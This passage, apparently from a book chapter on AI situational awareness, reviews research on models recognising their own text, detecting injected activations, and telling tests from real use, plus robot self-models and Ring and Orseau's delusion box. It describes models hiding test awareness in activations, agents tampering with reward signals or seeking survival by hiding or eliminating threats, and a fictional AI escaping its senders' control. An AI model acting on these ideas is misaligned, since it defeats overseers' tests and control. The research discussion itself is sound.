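| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 20 of 24 | 78% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 9 billion | 40 of 40 | 9% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 36 billion | 0 of 64 | 0% |

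Across the 25 models, having the mark and being able to use it correlated only moderately with the total number of parameters (0.42), and hardly at all with the number of parameters used for each word (0.09) or with scores on a test of graduate-level science (0.07). A developer could not have predicted from a model's size or test score whether it would recognise its own messages.

The three Qwen models have the same architecture and size, so the change in the latest one looks sudden. Part of the change comes from formatting. Qwen3.8-27B's chat format puts an empty reasoning section before the Assistant's earlier messages, while the two older models' formats do not. When Li and colleagues removed this section and had the model answer without reasoning, the probability of "you" fell from 79% to 10%. With reasoning, the model still claimed 63% of its messages as its own, far more than the older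 models did, so formatting does not explain all of the change.

The result also depends on where the test message appears in the conversation. Gemma-4-31B showed neither the mark nor recognition when the message opened the conversation, but showed both when the message answered a user's request. Someone who used only the first arrangement would have concluded that the model lacked the ability, and might later have mistaken a change in the test for a sudden change in the model.

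Neither study shows how quickly recognition appears during training. G. and Lindsey tested OLMo-3 only before post-training and after each post-training stage, so the change during supervised fine-tuning could have been steady or could have happened within a small part of that stage. Li and colleagues compared only finished models.

Li and colleagues suspect that the mark forms when developers use reinforcement learning to train models as agents, because an agent does better if it can keep its own records separate from everything else it reads. They propose testing models before and after such training. If they are right, recognition would tend to appear shortly before developers give a model tools and longer tasks, leaving less time to study it.

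Further training can also take the ability away. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studied models that began to behave badly in general after training on narrow sets of bad examples. After this training, the models recognised their own output no better than chance. Training them to recognise it could reverse or prevent the bad behaviour. A developer who measured recognition before fine-tuning would therefore have to measure it again afterwards.

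## What language models know about their internal states and their situation

In the haggis experiment, changing what Llama had stored while reading a question changed whether it disowned an inserted sentence. The same kind of tampering can show, more broadly, whether a model can report changes that researchers make to its internal states.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, a long list of numbers, its activations, represents each word. In *concept injection*, researchers record the activations $h_c$ while the model reads about a concept $c$, such as bread, and subtract the average $\bar{h}$ for neutral text. They then add the difference to the activations $h$ in an unrelated conversation:

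$$v_c = h_c - \bar{h}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v_c.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. The words in the conversation stay the same, so any change in the model's answer must come from the injection.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher might inject a thought and asked whether they detected one. In one trial, the injected pattern represented the difference between text in capitals and ordinary text, and Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, reports that Lindsey's models never claimed to detect an injected thought in 100 trials without one.

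Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate and depends on the state it describes. A model that says it is a language model because developers trained it to say so fails the second condition. The model also must not infer its state from its own earlier words, so it matters that Opus 4.1 reported the injection before writing anything about shouting. Finally, Lindsey requires the model to represent the fact *that* it has the state. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and it writes "I am thinking about love", the push alone could explain the sentence. First asking the model whether there is any injected thought makes this explanation less likely, but Lindsey does not claim to have directly shown that the last condition holds.

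### What the models detect

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B detected 54% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 32%. Neither reported an injection when there was none. But they named the right concept at most 14% of the time, and three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". If the models had had partial information about the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is.

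Some of the detections are also doubtful. At many layers, an injection made Qwen just as likely to say that *another* model had received one as to say that it had itself. At one of the better layers, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so a general tendency to say yes explains only part of the result. In smaller models, that tendency may explain all of it. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injection raised the score for "yes" no more on the question about injected thoughts than on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater.

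Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models can distinguish a change to their activations from an unusual prompt. In some trials they injected a concept into the model's activations, and in others they used only the wording of the prompt to steer the model towards it. Four open models often mistook the prompted trials for injected ones, even when explicitly instructed to tell them apart. Such models may still detect injections, but a model's report of an injection is not enough to conclude that one occurred.

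### An ability that depends on the question

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first exchange of a conversation and removed them before asking about them. The model could therefore detect an injection only by using what it had stored earlier. At first it seemed unable to do this, answering "yes" with a probability of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one.

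The researchers then added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a model can retrieve information from its earlier processing. Without any change to the model's weights, the probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, while the false alarm rate rose only to 0.8%.

The information was already present in earlier layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the network's final step, which turns activations into word probabilities, to those layers. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layer 60 of 64, but the last two or three layers greatly reduced it.

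The other results don't fit well with the idea that the document taught Qwen how to introspect. With a vaguer question, about whether some concept seemed especially prominent, adding meaningless filler text gave the best accuracy (84%). In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%, worse than guessing. Nobody could have predicted which prompt would bring out the ability in which model.

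*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces part of the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. Some features in the later layers promote the answer "no" by default. Features in earlier layers suppress this default when a disturbance activates them strongly enough. The model's failure to report disturbances seems to come largely from training to refuse requests. Removing the internal direction associated with refusal raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a single trained list of numbers to the model's activations raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts left out of that training, without adding false alarms.

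### When the ability appears

OLMo's developers publish checkpoints from every stage of training, and three research groups have used them to look for the moment when such abilities arise.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that the pretrained model claimed to detect injections whether or not there were any. It still could not tell the difference after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training brought false alarms close to zero, and the model correctly detected a moderate share of injections. This improvement seems to depend on comparing better and worse replies, since training only on the better replies did not work and reversing the preferences made the model worse.

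Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, used meaningless disturbances in place of concepts. They either set random activations to zero (dropout) or added random noise. All eight models they tested, including the recent Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B, reached an accuracy of about 80% or more when asked which of two sentences had been disturbed, and most reached 100%. OLMo acquired this ability late in pretraining, well before it could reliably say whether a single sentence had been disturbed.

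In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed one of nine sentences. They asked the model which one, and also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to find it. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

| Test given to OLMo (32 billion parameters) | When it succeeds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A probe finds the disturbed sentence among nine | 37% before any training, 98% after 8.4 billion words or parts of words | Rubin and colleagues |
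| The model names the disturbed sentence among nine | 11% after the same 8.4 billion, 90% in the finished pretrained model | Rubin and colleagues |
| The model picks the disturbed sentence of two | Around chance for most of pretraining, then improves | Fornasiere and colleagues |
| The model says whether one sentence was disturbed | After supervised fine-tuning | Fornasiere and colleagues |
| The model detects an injected concept with almost no false alarms | After preference training | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* |

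The model could already locate a disturbance before post-training began, and a probe could locate one much earlier still. But someone who gave each checkpoint only the last test would see no success until preference training, and might conclude that the ability had appeared suddenly. We therefore cannot tell from a model's first success on a test when it acquired what it needed to succeed.

Using the probe to date the ability would be just as misleading, because the probe does better than chance even on a network with random weights, which cannot answer any question. An injection leaves a trace in the activations, and training the model to report that trace is a separate step. The results also depend on the details of the test. When Rubin and colleagues disturbed the finished pretrained model at layer 6 instead of layer 0, its accuracy fell from 90% to 38%.

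Ferrara found the same gap between activations and answers in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Over more than 78,000 measurements, no model's answers about whether its processing had been altered were more accurate than chance. In the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the changes, a probe of the activations was right 75% and 96% of the time. A model trained to report such changes correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones.

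This affects how much warning people get. Suppose the factory system's developer asks it once whether it can detect changes to its activations, gets a "no", and records the ability as absent. A customer later adds a page about language models to the system's instructions, and the ability appears the same day. The system has had no further training, so a developer watching only for new checkpoints would have no reason to repeat the test.

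### From internal states to circumstances

A model's internal states can also carry information about its circumstances. Some developers use dropout during training and switch it off afterwards, so a model that could recognise dropout would have a clue that it was in training. Fornasiere and colleagues applied either dropout or noise to Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, and both models were better at saying which when the disturbance was stronger, although no published document suggests that either was trained with dropout. This pattern did not appear with about 50 pairs of unrelated labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate". Many developers no longer use dropout, so this clue would often be missing, but text provides plenty of other clues.

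*Situational awareness* is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its present circumstances, and its ability to use that knowledge. Berglund and colleagues made an early attempt to measure part of it in *Taken out of context* (2023). They trained models on descriptions of fictional chatbots, such as one that always answers in German, without giving any examples of the behaviour. They then tested whether the models would behave like the chatbot when a prompt named it. The models sometimes succeeded, and larger ones did better, but only after training on many rewordings of each description.

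The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine, Chughtai and colleagues published in 2024, contains more than 13,000 questions about what a model is, what it can do and where it is being used. Claude 3 Opus, the best of the 16 models they tested, still performed far below humans on some tasks. One part of the dataset has 400 items, half from tests and half from real use, and the model must tell which is which. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*.

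Current developers look for evaluation awareness both in what a model writes and in its activations. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these figures for individual turns in conversations designed to test the model's behaviour:

| Signs that the model took the conversation for a test | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear signs in the activations | 9.4% |
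| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

The activations showed clear signs of awareness in 6.8% of turns, and in more than 95% of those turns the text gave no sign of it. Counted by whole conversation, the activations suggested awareness in about 29% of cases.

Some evidence suggests that Claude can tell tests from ordinary work. According to RoboRhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (2026), Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in Claude's activations on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, but in under 1% of real sessions. Real sessions cover much more than programming, so part of the difference may come from the kind of task.

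Models' awareness of being tested seems to be increasing across releases. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did and that its activations largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour have so far been modest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks how often the model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded, and lists evaluation awareness among the reasons good test results do not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. Fornasiere and colleagues quote an Anthropic report that most long programming episodes already showed awareness of a grader at the start of reinforcement learning.

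### Whether evaluation awareness grows smoothly

If evaluation awareness grew predictably with model size, developers could forecast when their tests would stop being trustworthy. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports such a pattern in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Manek (2026) tested 11 models in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* and found no such pattern.

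Both studies used the same kind of probe. The researchers took 203 pairs of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other real use, and computed the average difference between the activations at each layer. This difference defines a direction. They then measured how far the activations for each of the 400 test and real-use items pointed along it, which gave each item a score $s$, and calculated

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{real use}} > s_{\text{test}}).$$

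Take one item of each kind at random. An AUROC of 0.75 means that the real-use item has the higher score 75% of the time. A value of 0.5 means that the scores say nothing, and 1 means that they separate the two kinds perfectly. A value of 0.25 is as informative as 0.75, because one only has to reverse the direction. The 2025 study therefore used the distance from 0.5 and fitted a power law,

$$|\text{AUROC} - 0.5| \approx aN^b,$$

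where $N$ is the number of parameters and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in size multiplies the distance by the same factor. This cannot continue for long, because the distance can never exceed 0.5. If it doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 and then to 0.4, the next doubling would be impossible.

Manek took the best layer of each model and also simply asked the models to classify the same items.

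| Model | Parameters | Best probe score (AUROC) | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.754 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 | 61% |
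| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 | 51% |

The gap between the two largest Qwen models could easily be due to chance, because with 400 items each score has an error of about 0.025 by a standard approximation. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the fall from 0.792 to 0.690, and even less plausible for the decline in Gemma 2.

The two studies disagree partly because they chose different models. The 2025 study left out Qwen because it showed unusual patterns and might have been trained on the test questions, and the study's appendix shows that Qwen did not follow the rise. Manek looked for signs that the models had memorised the items and found none. The 2025 study names only ten models in the four families it kept, and three of those families contribute just one or two sizes. Its smooth curve therefore mostly compares models from different companies, which differ in much more than size.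 However, Manek tested Gemma 2 and the 2025 study tested Gemma 3, so a decline in Gemma 2 does not refute a rise in Gemma 3.

The probe may also respond to a prompt's format rather than to evaluation awareness, since tests tend to have numbered options and tidy instructions. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that standard probes labelled more than 94% of real-use prompts as tests when those prompts were in benchmark format. A probe built from prompts with matched formats tracked the actual context better. In the 2025 study, GPT-OSS-20B's score also changed substantially with the template used to format the conversation.

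The table also shows that a probe score is a poor guide to what a model will do with the information. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model has the best probe score in its family but did slightly worse than chance when asked. Neither study supports a forecast for the largest current models, and Manek's results give reason not to assume that a small model's score is an upper or lower limit for a larger one.

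### Self-knowledge or facts about AI

A model that can tell exam questions from customers' requests may know a lot about tests and nothing about itself, since a person who had never heard of the model could do the same. Similarly, a model can learn from text that language models have a training cutoff and no body, and repeat this in the first person.

One test of real self-knowledge is whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than other models do. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to name a particular word, such as the fourth, of a reply they had not yet written, without reasoning first. They chose questions that different models answer differently, so that general knowledge would not help much. On average the models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, though even the best got only about 60% of the words right. GPT-5.2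 also predicted how it would decide an ethical dilemma after long reasoning, and these predictions matched its later decisions better than its immediate answers did.

Other evidence suggests that models lack privileged access to their internal states. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's answers matched its own word probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. The survey describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

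However, a system may not need privileged access to become situationally aware. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that better reasoning is enough. If a model has read that safety tests use increasingly sensitive questions, and a conversation follows that pattern, it can infer that it is probably being tested. If it also knows that developers retrain models that fail, it can infer that failing would lead to its own retraining. The same rules of logic apply whether the subject is medicine or the reasoner itself, so developers cannot improve a model's reasoning about medicine without also improving its reasoning about itself.

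This is a strong argument about inference, but Sahoo and colleagues assume that the model starts with some true statements about itself, and they do not measure how far current models get. Pretraining can supply general premises, such as how companies test AI, but not which server the factory system runs on or whether the inspector is in the building today.

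## What sensors, live data and tools add

The factory system needs a source of current information, such as the visitors' log, to find out whether the inspector is in the building today. It also needs some way to act in order to respond. Developers have added both to AI systems over several years. The table lists these additions roughly from the loosest connection with the world to the tightest.

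| Channel | Common in deployed systems since | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed training data | The first language models | Every model starts from it |
| Live retrieval | 2023 | Standard in the main chatbots |
| Tools that act | 2025 | Spreading fast, especially in programming |
| Lasting memory | 2024–25 | Common, usually as notes outside the weights |
| Learning during use | Not yet common in language models | Mostly research |
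| Physical sensors and motors | Decades ago, in robots that repeat set movements | More flexible robots are starting to work near people |

### What each channel makes possible

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) compares learning from *fixed training data* to overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes between different years, settings and speakers. A listener could learn a lot about people this way without working out what year it was. With only this kind of data, the factory system may be able to explain why motors overheat but not detect that motor 3 overheated this morning.

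*Live retrieval* supplies some of the missing facts. Bing Chat and Google Bard were early examples of chatbots that could search the web. With a search tool, the factory system can look up today's price of bearings. It might also find a report of a shortage that its own orders caused, but only if someone has written one.

Some tools let a system cause a change and see the result. A coding agent edits a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, often within a minute. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agent products. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site that hosts code, has more than doubled since late 2025. Users of Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

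*Lasting memory* carries information from one session to the next. OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it to users' past conversations in April 2025. With memory, the factory system can retain the lesson that the faster line burns out motor 3, which it might otherwise rediscover every Monday. It can also pursue a plan for months. This kind of learning is fairly easy to inspect because people can read the stored notes, and they can also delete them.

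*Learning during use* changes the weights, which are much harder to read. Safety tests would also go out of date, because the model would keep changing slightly after passing them. One obstacle is that training on new material tends to overwrite what a model already knows. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presents a method for retaining that knowledge. NYU Center for Data Science's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a world model for robots that adjusts while it plans, for example when an object weighs less than expected.

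*Physical sensors and motors* would let the factory system check a bearing itself instead of relying on a technician's log entry. The sensors would also detect events that nobody thought to write down.

### The missing loop

Kulveit and colleagues start from active inference, a neuroscience theory that living things constantly reduce the gap between what they predict and what they sense. They can do this by changing their predictions or by changing the world. A person who expects to be warm but feels cold can revise the expectation or close the window.

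Kulveit and colleagues argue that language models already fit most of this description. A model's output is a kind of action, since people carry out its plans, other programs use its text, and some of that text appears on web pages. In 2023, models mainly lacked a fast way to perceive the effects of their output. Developers trained a new generation only about once a year, and the effects of one model's output mostly did not reach the next model's training.

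They foresaw three ways to close the loop, each tighter than the one before:

1. A model's published text becomes training data for the next model.
2. Developers fine-tune later versions on conversations with users.
3. The model's weights change continuously in response to its own outputs and users' replies.

They expected companies to do this because customers want AI that adapts quickly and acts independently. They also expected that as the loop tightened, models would become more self-aware, in the functional sense of knowing more about themselves and their situation, and would develop a tendency to change the world to match their predictions.

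Their argument about self-awareness uses the example of a person whose only sensory input is a stream of pictures from dozens of security cameras. She has to work out which of the people on the screens is her. Knowing her hair colour would help, but waving a hand would help much more.

Suppose there are 36 people on the screens and 12 of them have her hair colour, which leaves her with 12 candidates. If she waves instead, and each of the other 35 people has a 1% chance of waving at the same moment, the expected number of false matches is $35 \times 0.01 = 0.35$. A second wave at another moment reduces it to $35 \times 0.01^2 = 0.0035$. Waving would work even if everyone looked identical, but not if the pictures arrived a year late and out of order, which was roughly a language model's position in 2023.

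The factory system could do the same thing. If it received production counts from ten factories without being told which one it controlled, it could briefly slow the line at an odd moment and check which count fell. This would reveal which factory it controlled, but not who could switch it off.

### What happened to the prediction

Companies did give models much tighter feedback loops, but mostly within a single task, where an agent acts, reads the result and acts again. Kulveit and colleagues had counted web search, training environments and learning from the prompt as only minimal versions of the loop, because a model's actions in use did not affect its later training.

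Models' self-knowledge has also grown, which fits the prediction, though it is hard to tell how much of this the loop caused. Newer Claude models more often mention that they are being tested, and OLMo distinguished its own text more sharply after reinforcement learning.

But OLMo had begun to recognise its own text after supervised fine-tuning on replies from other sources, so some recognition can develop without a loop. Newer models also reason better, which by itself would help them infer that they are being tested. A good experiment would train two copies of a model on similar data and let only one see the effects of its actions. *From Prediction to Self* included a control of this kind for its small network, but comparisons between released language models don't.

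The predicted tendency to change the world has less support. A forecaster that developers retrain on the effects of its own forecasts can drift towards self-fulfilling ones, as in the bank example, but this can happen without any aim to change the world. Learning during use, the tightest of the three routes, is still rare in language models, so the prediction has not yet been tested under the most demanding conditions.

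### Robots that find and model their own bodies

Robots test the waving argument more directly. *Robot in the mirror* (2020) describes an earlier robot that found its own hand in a camera image by moving its wrist rhythmically and looking for pixels that moved with the same rhythm.

In 2006, engineers built a four-legged robot that inferred its whole body plan. It had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, but no information about how its parts were connected. The robot made a random movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated 15 models of itself that might explain the result. It then searched for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, made that movement, and used the result to improve the models. After 16 movements, it used its best model to plan how to walk.

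When the engineers removed the lower part of one leg, the robot repeated the process, inferred that the leg was shorter, and found a new gait. Damaged robots that relied on physical trial and error needed hundreds or thousands of tests. But this robot kept its earlier body plan after the damage and considered only changes in the size of its limbs. The engineers also took the model for the walking tests from the most successful of 30 runs.

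More recent robots learn their shape from cameras. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) used 12,000 small images from one ordinary camera to train and test a 333-kilobyte model of an arm with four joints. The model predicts which points in space the arm will occupy for any set of joint angles, so the robot can plan a path around an obstacle.

A robot's body can change once it is in use, and *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) notes that the robot's model of its body may then be inaccurate. When Hu and colleagues fitted their robot arm with a bent part, the model's predicted images stopped matching the camera's. Retraining the model on new images restored the match. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) explains that the method depended on clean images against a white background. Few workplaces can provide those conditions.

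Soft robots are harder to model because they can bend almost anywhere and often have no sensors in their joints. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying 3D Representation and Control of Diverse Robots with a Single Camera*, filmed several robots, some of them soft, with 12 cameras for two to three hours each as they moved at random. After that, one camera was enough to control them. One robotic hand placed its fingertips within 4 mm of their targets. Without retraining, a soft platform came within about 7 mm of its target even after the researchers attached 350 g of weights that tilted it. It could compensate because the camera kept showing how far it was from the target.

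These systems did not have to work out which body in the picture was theirs. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a humanoid robot with 29 joints could do so. A network received the robot's joint readings and the outlines of all the bodies in a video frame, with none labelled as the robot's. The network was trained to match the readings to the frame from the same moment rather than to frames from other moments. Only the robot's own outline reliably changed with its joint readings, so the network learned to pick out that outline.

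The researchers trained and tested this method on 25,667 real frames that included a human and 9,000 simulated frames that included an identical robot. The method identified the right body 99.7% of the time beside the human and 99.5% of the time beside the other robot, where movement could distinguish the two bodies but appearance could not.

The robot then learned a three-dimensional model of its body from the outlines it had chosen. To test how much the model depended on correct choices, Chen and colleagues deliberately swapped some of the outlines. They measured the overlap between the predicted and actual body, where 1 is a perfect match.

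| Outlines that showed the robot's own body | Overlap |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.11 |

At 50%, the choice of outline is no better than a coin toss. Just above that point, getting slightly better at telling self from other makes the self-model much better. So if a robot steadily improved at drawing that boundary, its self-model could improve quite abruptly, although the researchers did not track these changes during learning.

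A robot can acquire a self-model from only a few hours of movement, and the model can be smaller than a photograph. But these models describe only shape and motion. The humanoid's self-model has no information about its emergency stop. The humanoid also still has only modest control of its body, bringing its hand within 100 mm of a lamp in 44 of 50 attempts.

### How little data could be enough

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* suggests that a sufficiently capable mind would need very little data. In the story, humanity has an average IQ of 140 and sees stars flicker once a second in a pattern that encodes a picture of about 4.2 million bits, sent by beings who are running our universe as a simulation. A second picture arrives ten years later, then a third. By the fifth, scientists can predict almost exactly what they will see. At the story's rates, the ten years between pictures last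 about five thousandths of a second for the senders.

Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. There is a limit to how much anyone can learn from data, but he thinks people are nowhere near it. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Twenty perfectly informative bits could therefore pick out one hypothesis from about a million.

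A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal replies that most data are far less informative. Once a few frames have shown that the apple accelerates steadily, frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. A webcam also can't detect the facts that would distinguish one theory of gravity from another. The attraction between two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart is

$$F = \frac{Gm^2}{r^2} = \frac{6.7\times10^{-11} \times 0.1^2}{0.5^2} \approx 2.7\times10^{-12}\ \text{newtons}.$$

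In ten seconds, this would move each apple by about a billionth of a metre. (titotal gives roughly a tenth of this distance because of an arithmetic error, which does not affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls in the 1790s, but he needed a special balance, a 160 kg ball and a cage to keep out draughts.

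titotal illustrates the essay with pictures of an apple and some grass, and then reveals that both are computer graphics made without any law of gravity. Anyone who had deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about where they came from.

Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be one of the hypotheses the AI was considering, which is easier to defend than titotal's reading that the AI would think it fairly likely. Yudkowsky also accepts that a bit carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with, so the disagreement is about how much ordinary data reveal about the things a system needs to know. They may reveal a lot about general laws but often don't reveal much about local facts. For example, if a worn bearing and a late delivery would lower the production count by the same amount, no amount of intelligence can work out from the count alone which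 one caused the drop.

The 2006 robot is some evidence for both sides. By running about 250,000 simulations, it learned from 16 movements what might otherwise have taken hundreds, which shows that computation can replace a great deal of experience. But its success also depended on its choice of experiments. It was less likely to infer the right body plan when the engineers had it make 16 random movements instead. They had also told it in advance that its body was a flat arrangement of eight limbs, so it had far fewer hypotheses to consider than a physicist.

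The real world also limits how fast an AI can learn. Zhu notes that real environments often provide neither an easy way to start again after a failure nor an accurate simulator to practise in. A robot needs two hours to collect two hours of data from random movement, however fast the computer that learns from it. A company with 100 identical robots could collect the same amount of data in just over a minute, but slow effects would not appear any sooner.

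Some critics deny that text gives a model any knowledge of the world. Emily Bender and coauthors claim that a language model's text is not grounded in any model of the world. Giovanni Pezzulo and coauthors argue that living things understand the world because they learn by acting in it with a purpose. Kulveit and colleagues, who cite both groups, answer that language reflects the world, so a system that predicts language well must also model much of what the language describes. Zhu adds that text is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences.

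The criticism is more plausible if narrowed to the claim that text does not teach a system to connect words and numbers with the particular things in front of it. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the humanoid's joint angles and the same images. It chose the right body in 62% of the scenes with two robots and only 43% of those with a robot and a human. This is weak evidence that the model failed to make this connection, because it may not have understood the question. It could have solved every scene with a human by choosing the robot.

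Unlike a newborn mind with a webcam, a language model has already been trained on physics textbooks. It lacks current, local facts, and a single sensor or database connection can supply many of those at once.

### When the sensor becomes the goal

More sensors do not help if a system's goal is the reading itself. Suppose developers reward the factory system according to a counter at the end of the line. The system could raise the count by making more pumps or by passing the same pump under the counter repeatedly.

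In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this problem with an imaginary device they call a delusion box. The box sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent can choose a program $d_t$ for it, which turns the world's real output $o^e_t$ into what the agent observes:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

If the agent leaves the box alone, it sees the world as it is. (This differs from the self-delusion in the game with the prize and the frog, where the agent's observations were accurate and it drew the wrong conclusion from its own choice.)

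Ring and Orseau consider four idealised agents modelled on AIXI.

| What the agent seeks | Does it keep using the box? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Yes | It can set the reward signal to its maximum |
| Observations that show its goal is met | Yes | It can produce them immediately |
| Correct predictions of its observations | Yes | It can make the observations easy to predict |
| Knowledge of its environment | No | It learns nothing about the world from signals it wrote itself |

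For the reward-seeking agent, let $P$ be its confidence that it has a working box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it would get by honest work if it does. Rewards range from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if honest work would earn full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

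If honest work earns an average reward of 0.5, the agent needs at most 67% confidence to prefer cheating. If honest work earns 0.9, that threshold rises to 91%. An agent that does well honestly has less to gain from cheating, but some incentive remains whenever its average reward is below 1.

The third row of the table complicates the prediction that a closed loop would lead models to change the world. An agent whose only goal is for its predictions to come true may achieve that more easily by shutting the world out than by changing it.

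Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the reward-seeking agent can collect the maximum reward from the box for as long as its code stays intact, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. They suggest that the goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state, perhaps by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

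Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that the arguments about the box are not complete proofs. They also concern agents that explicitly plan to maximise future reward, whereas a trained network may simply repeat the behaviour that training rewarded and never consider tampering with the reward signal.

Hibbard's solution is to define the goal in terms of the agent's model of the world. The factory system would then try to increase the number of pumps it believes exist, and feeding itself a false count would not help. Hibbard acknowledges in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that this requires an accurate model. An agent that badly misunderstands its surroundings could do serious harm by mistake, which is a more urgent problem than false rewards.

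It can be hard to notice that a model is inaccurate. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (Chen and Tan, 2026) compared two self-models of a simulated robot arm that produced almost equally good images. One predicted the position of the arm's tip with an average error of 2.5 mm, the other with an error of 34 mm. Both models predicted that the movements planned with them would bring the arm within about 0.03 mm of the target, but it missed by 2.3 mm with the better model and 7.6 mm with the worse one. Only measuring the arm's position independently of the models revealed the difference. Similarly, in a factory, someone could compare the system's count with the number of pumps in the warehouse, provided that the system does not also control the warehouse records.

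### A finished model with a new permission

In *That Alien Message*, humanity understands the senders' physics but gains power over them only after the senders allow replies and humanity persuades them to grant access to their network. Humanity then breaks into their computers and has someone mix mailed chemicals that build tiny machines. The whole process, from the first conversation to the last step, takes three days of the senders' time.

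Ordinary products can also learn gradually but gain access suddenly. The factory system may have learned slowly to recommend good line speeds, but it gains control of the line as soon as the manager gives permission. If the vendor has sold the system to 1,000 factories and grants that permission in a software update, the loop closes in all of them overnight.

Some of this unused ability already exists. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. This is good evidence that people are cautious, but it also means that changing the settings could have a large effect even if the models don't improve.

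The usual reply is that developers control this step and can take it in stages. They can let a system read before they let it write, limit its spending, require a person to approve each action, and wait for good results before going further. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default. Anthropic found that experienced users increasingly let it run without approval, and describes this change as trust building up gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar process, in which AI has to perform well where less is at stake first.

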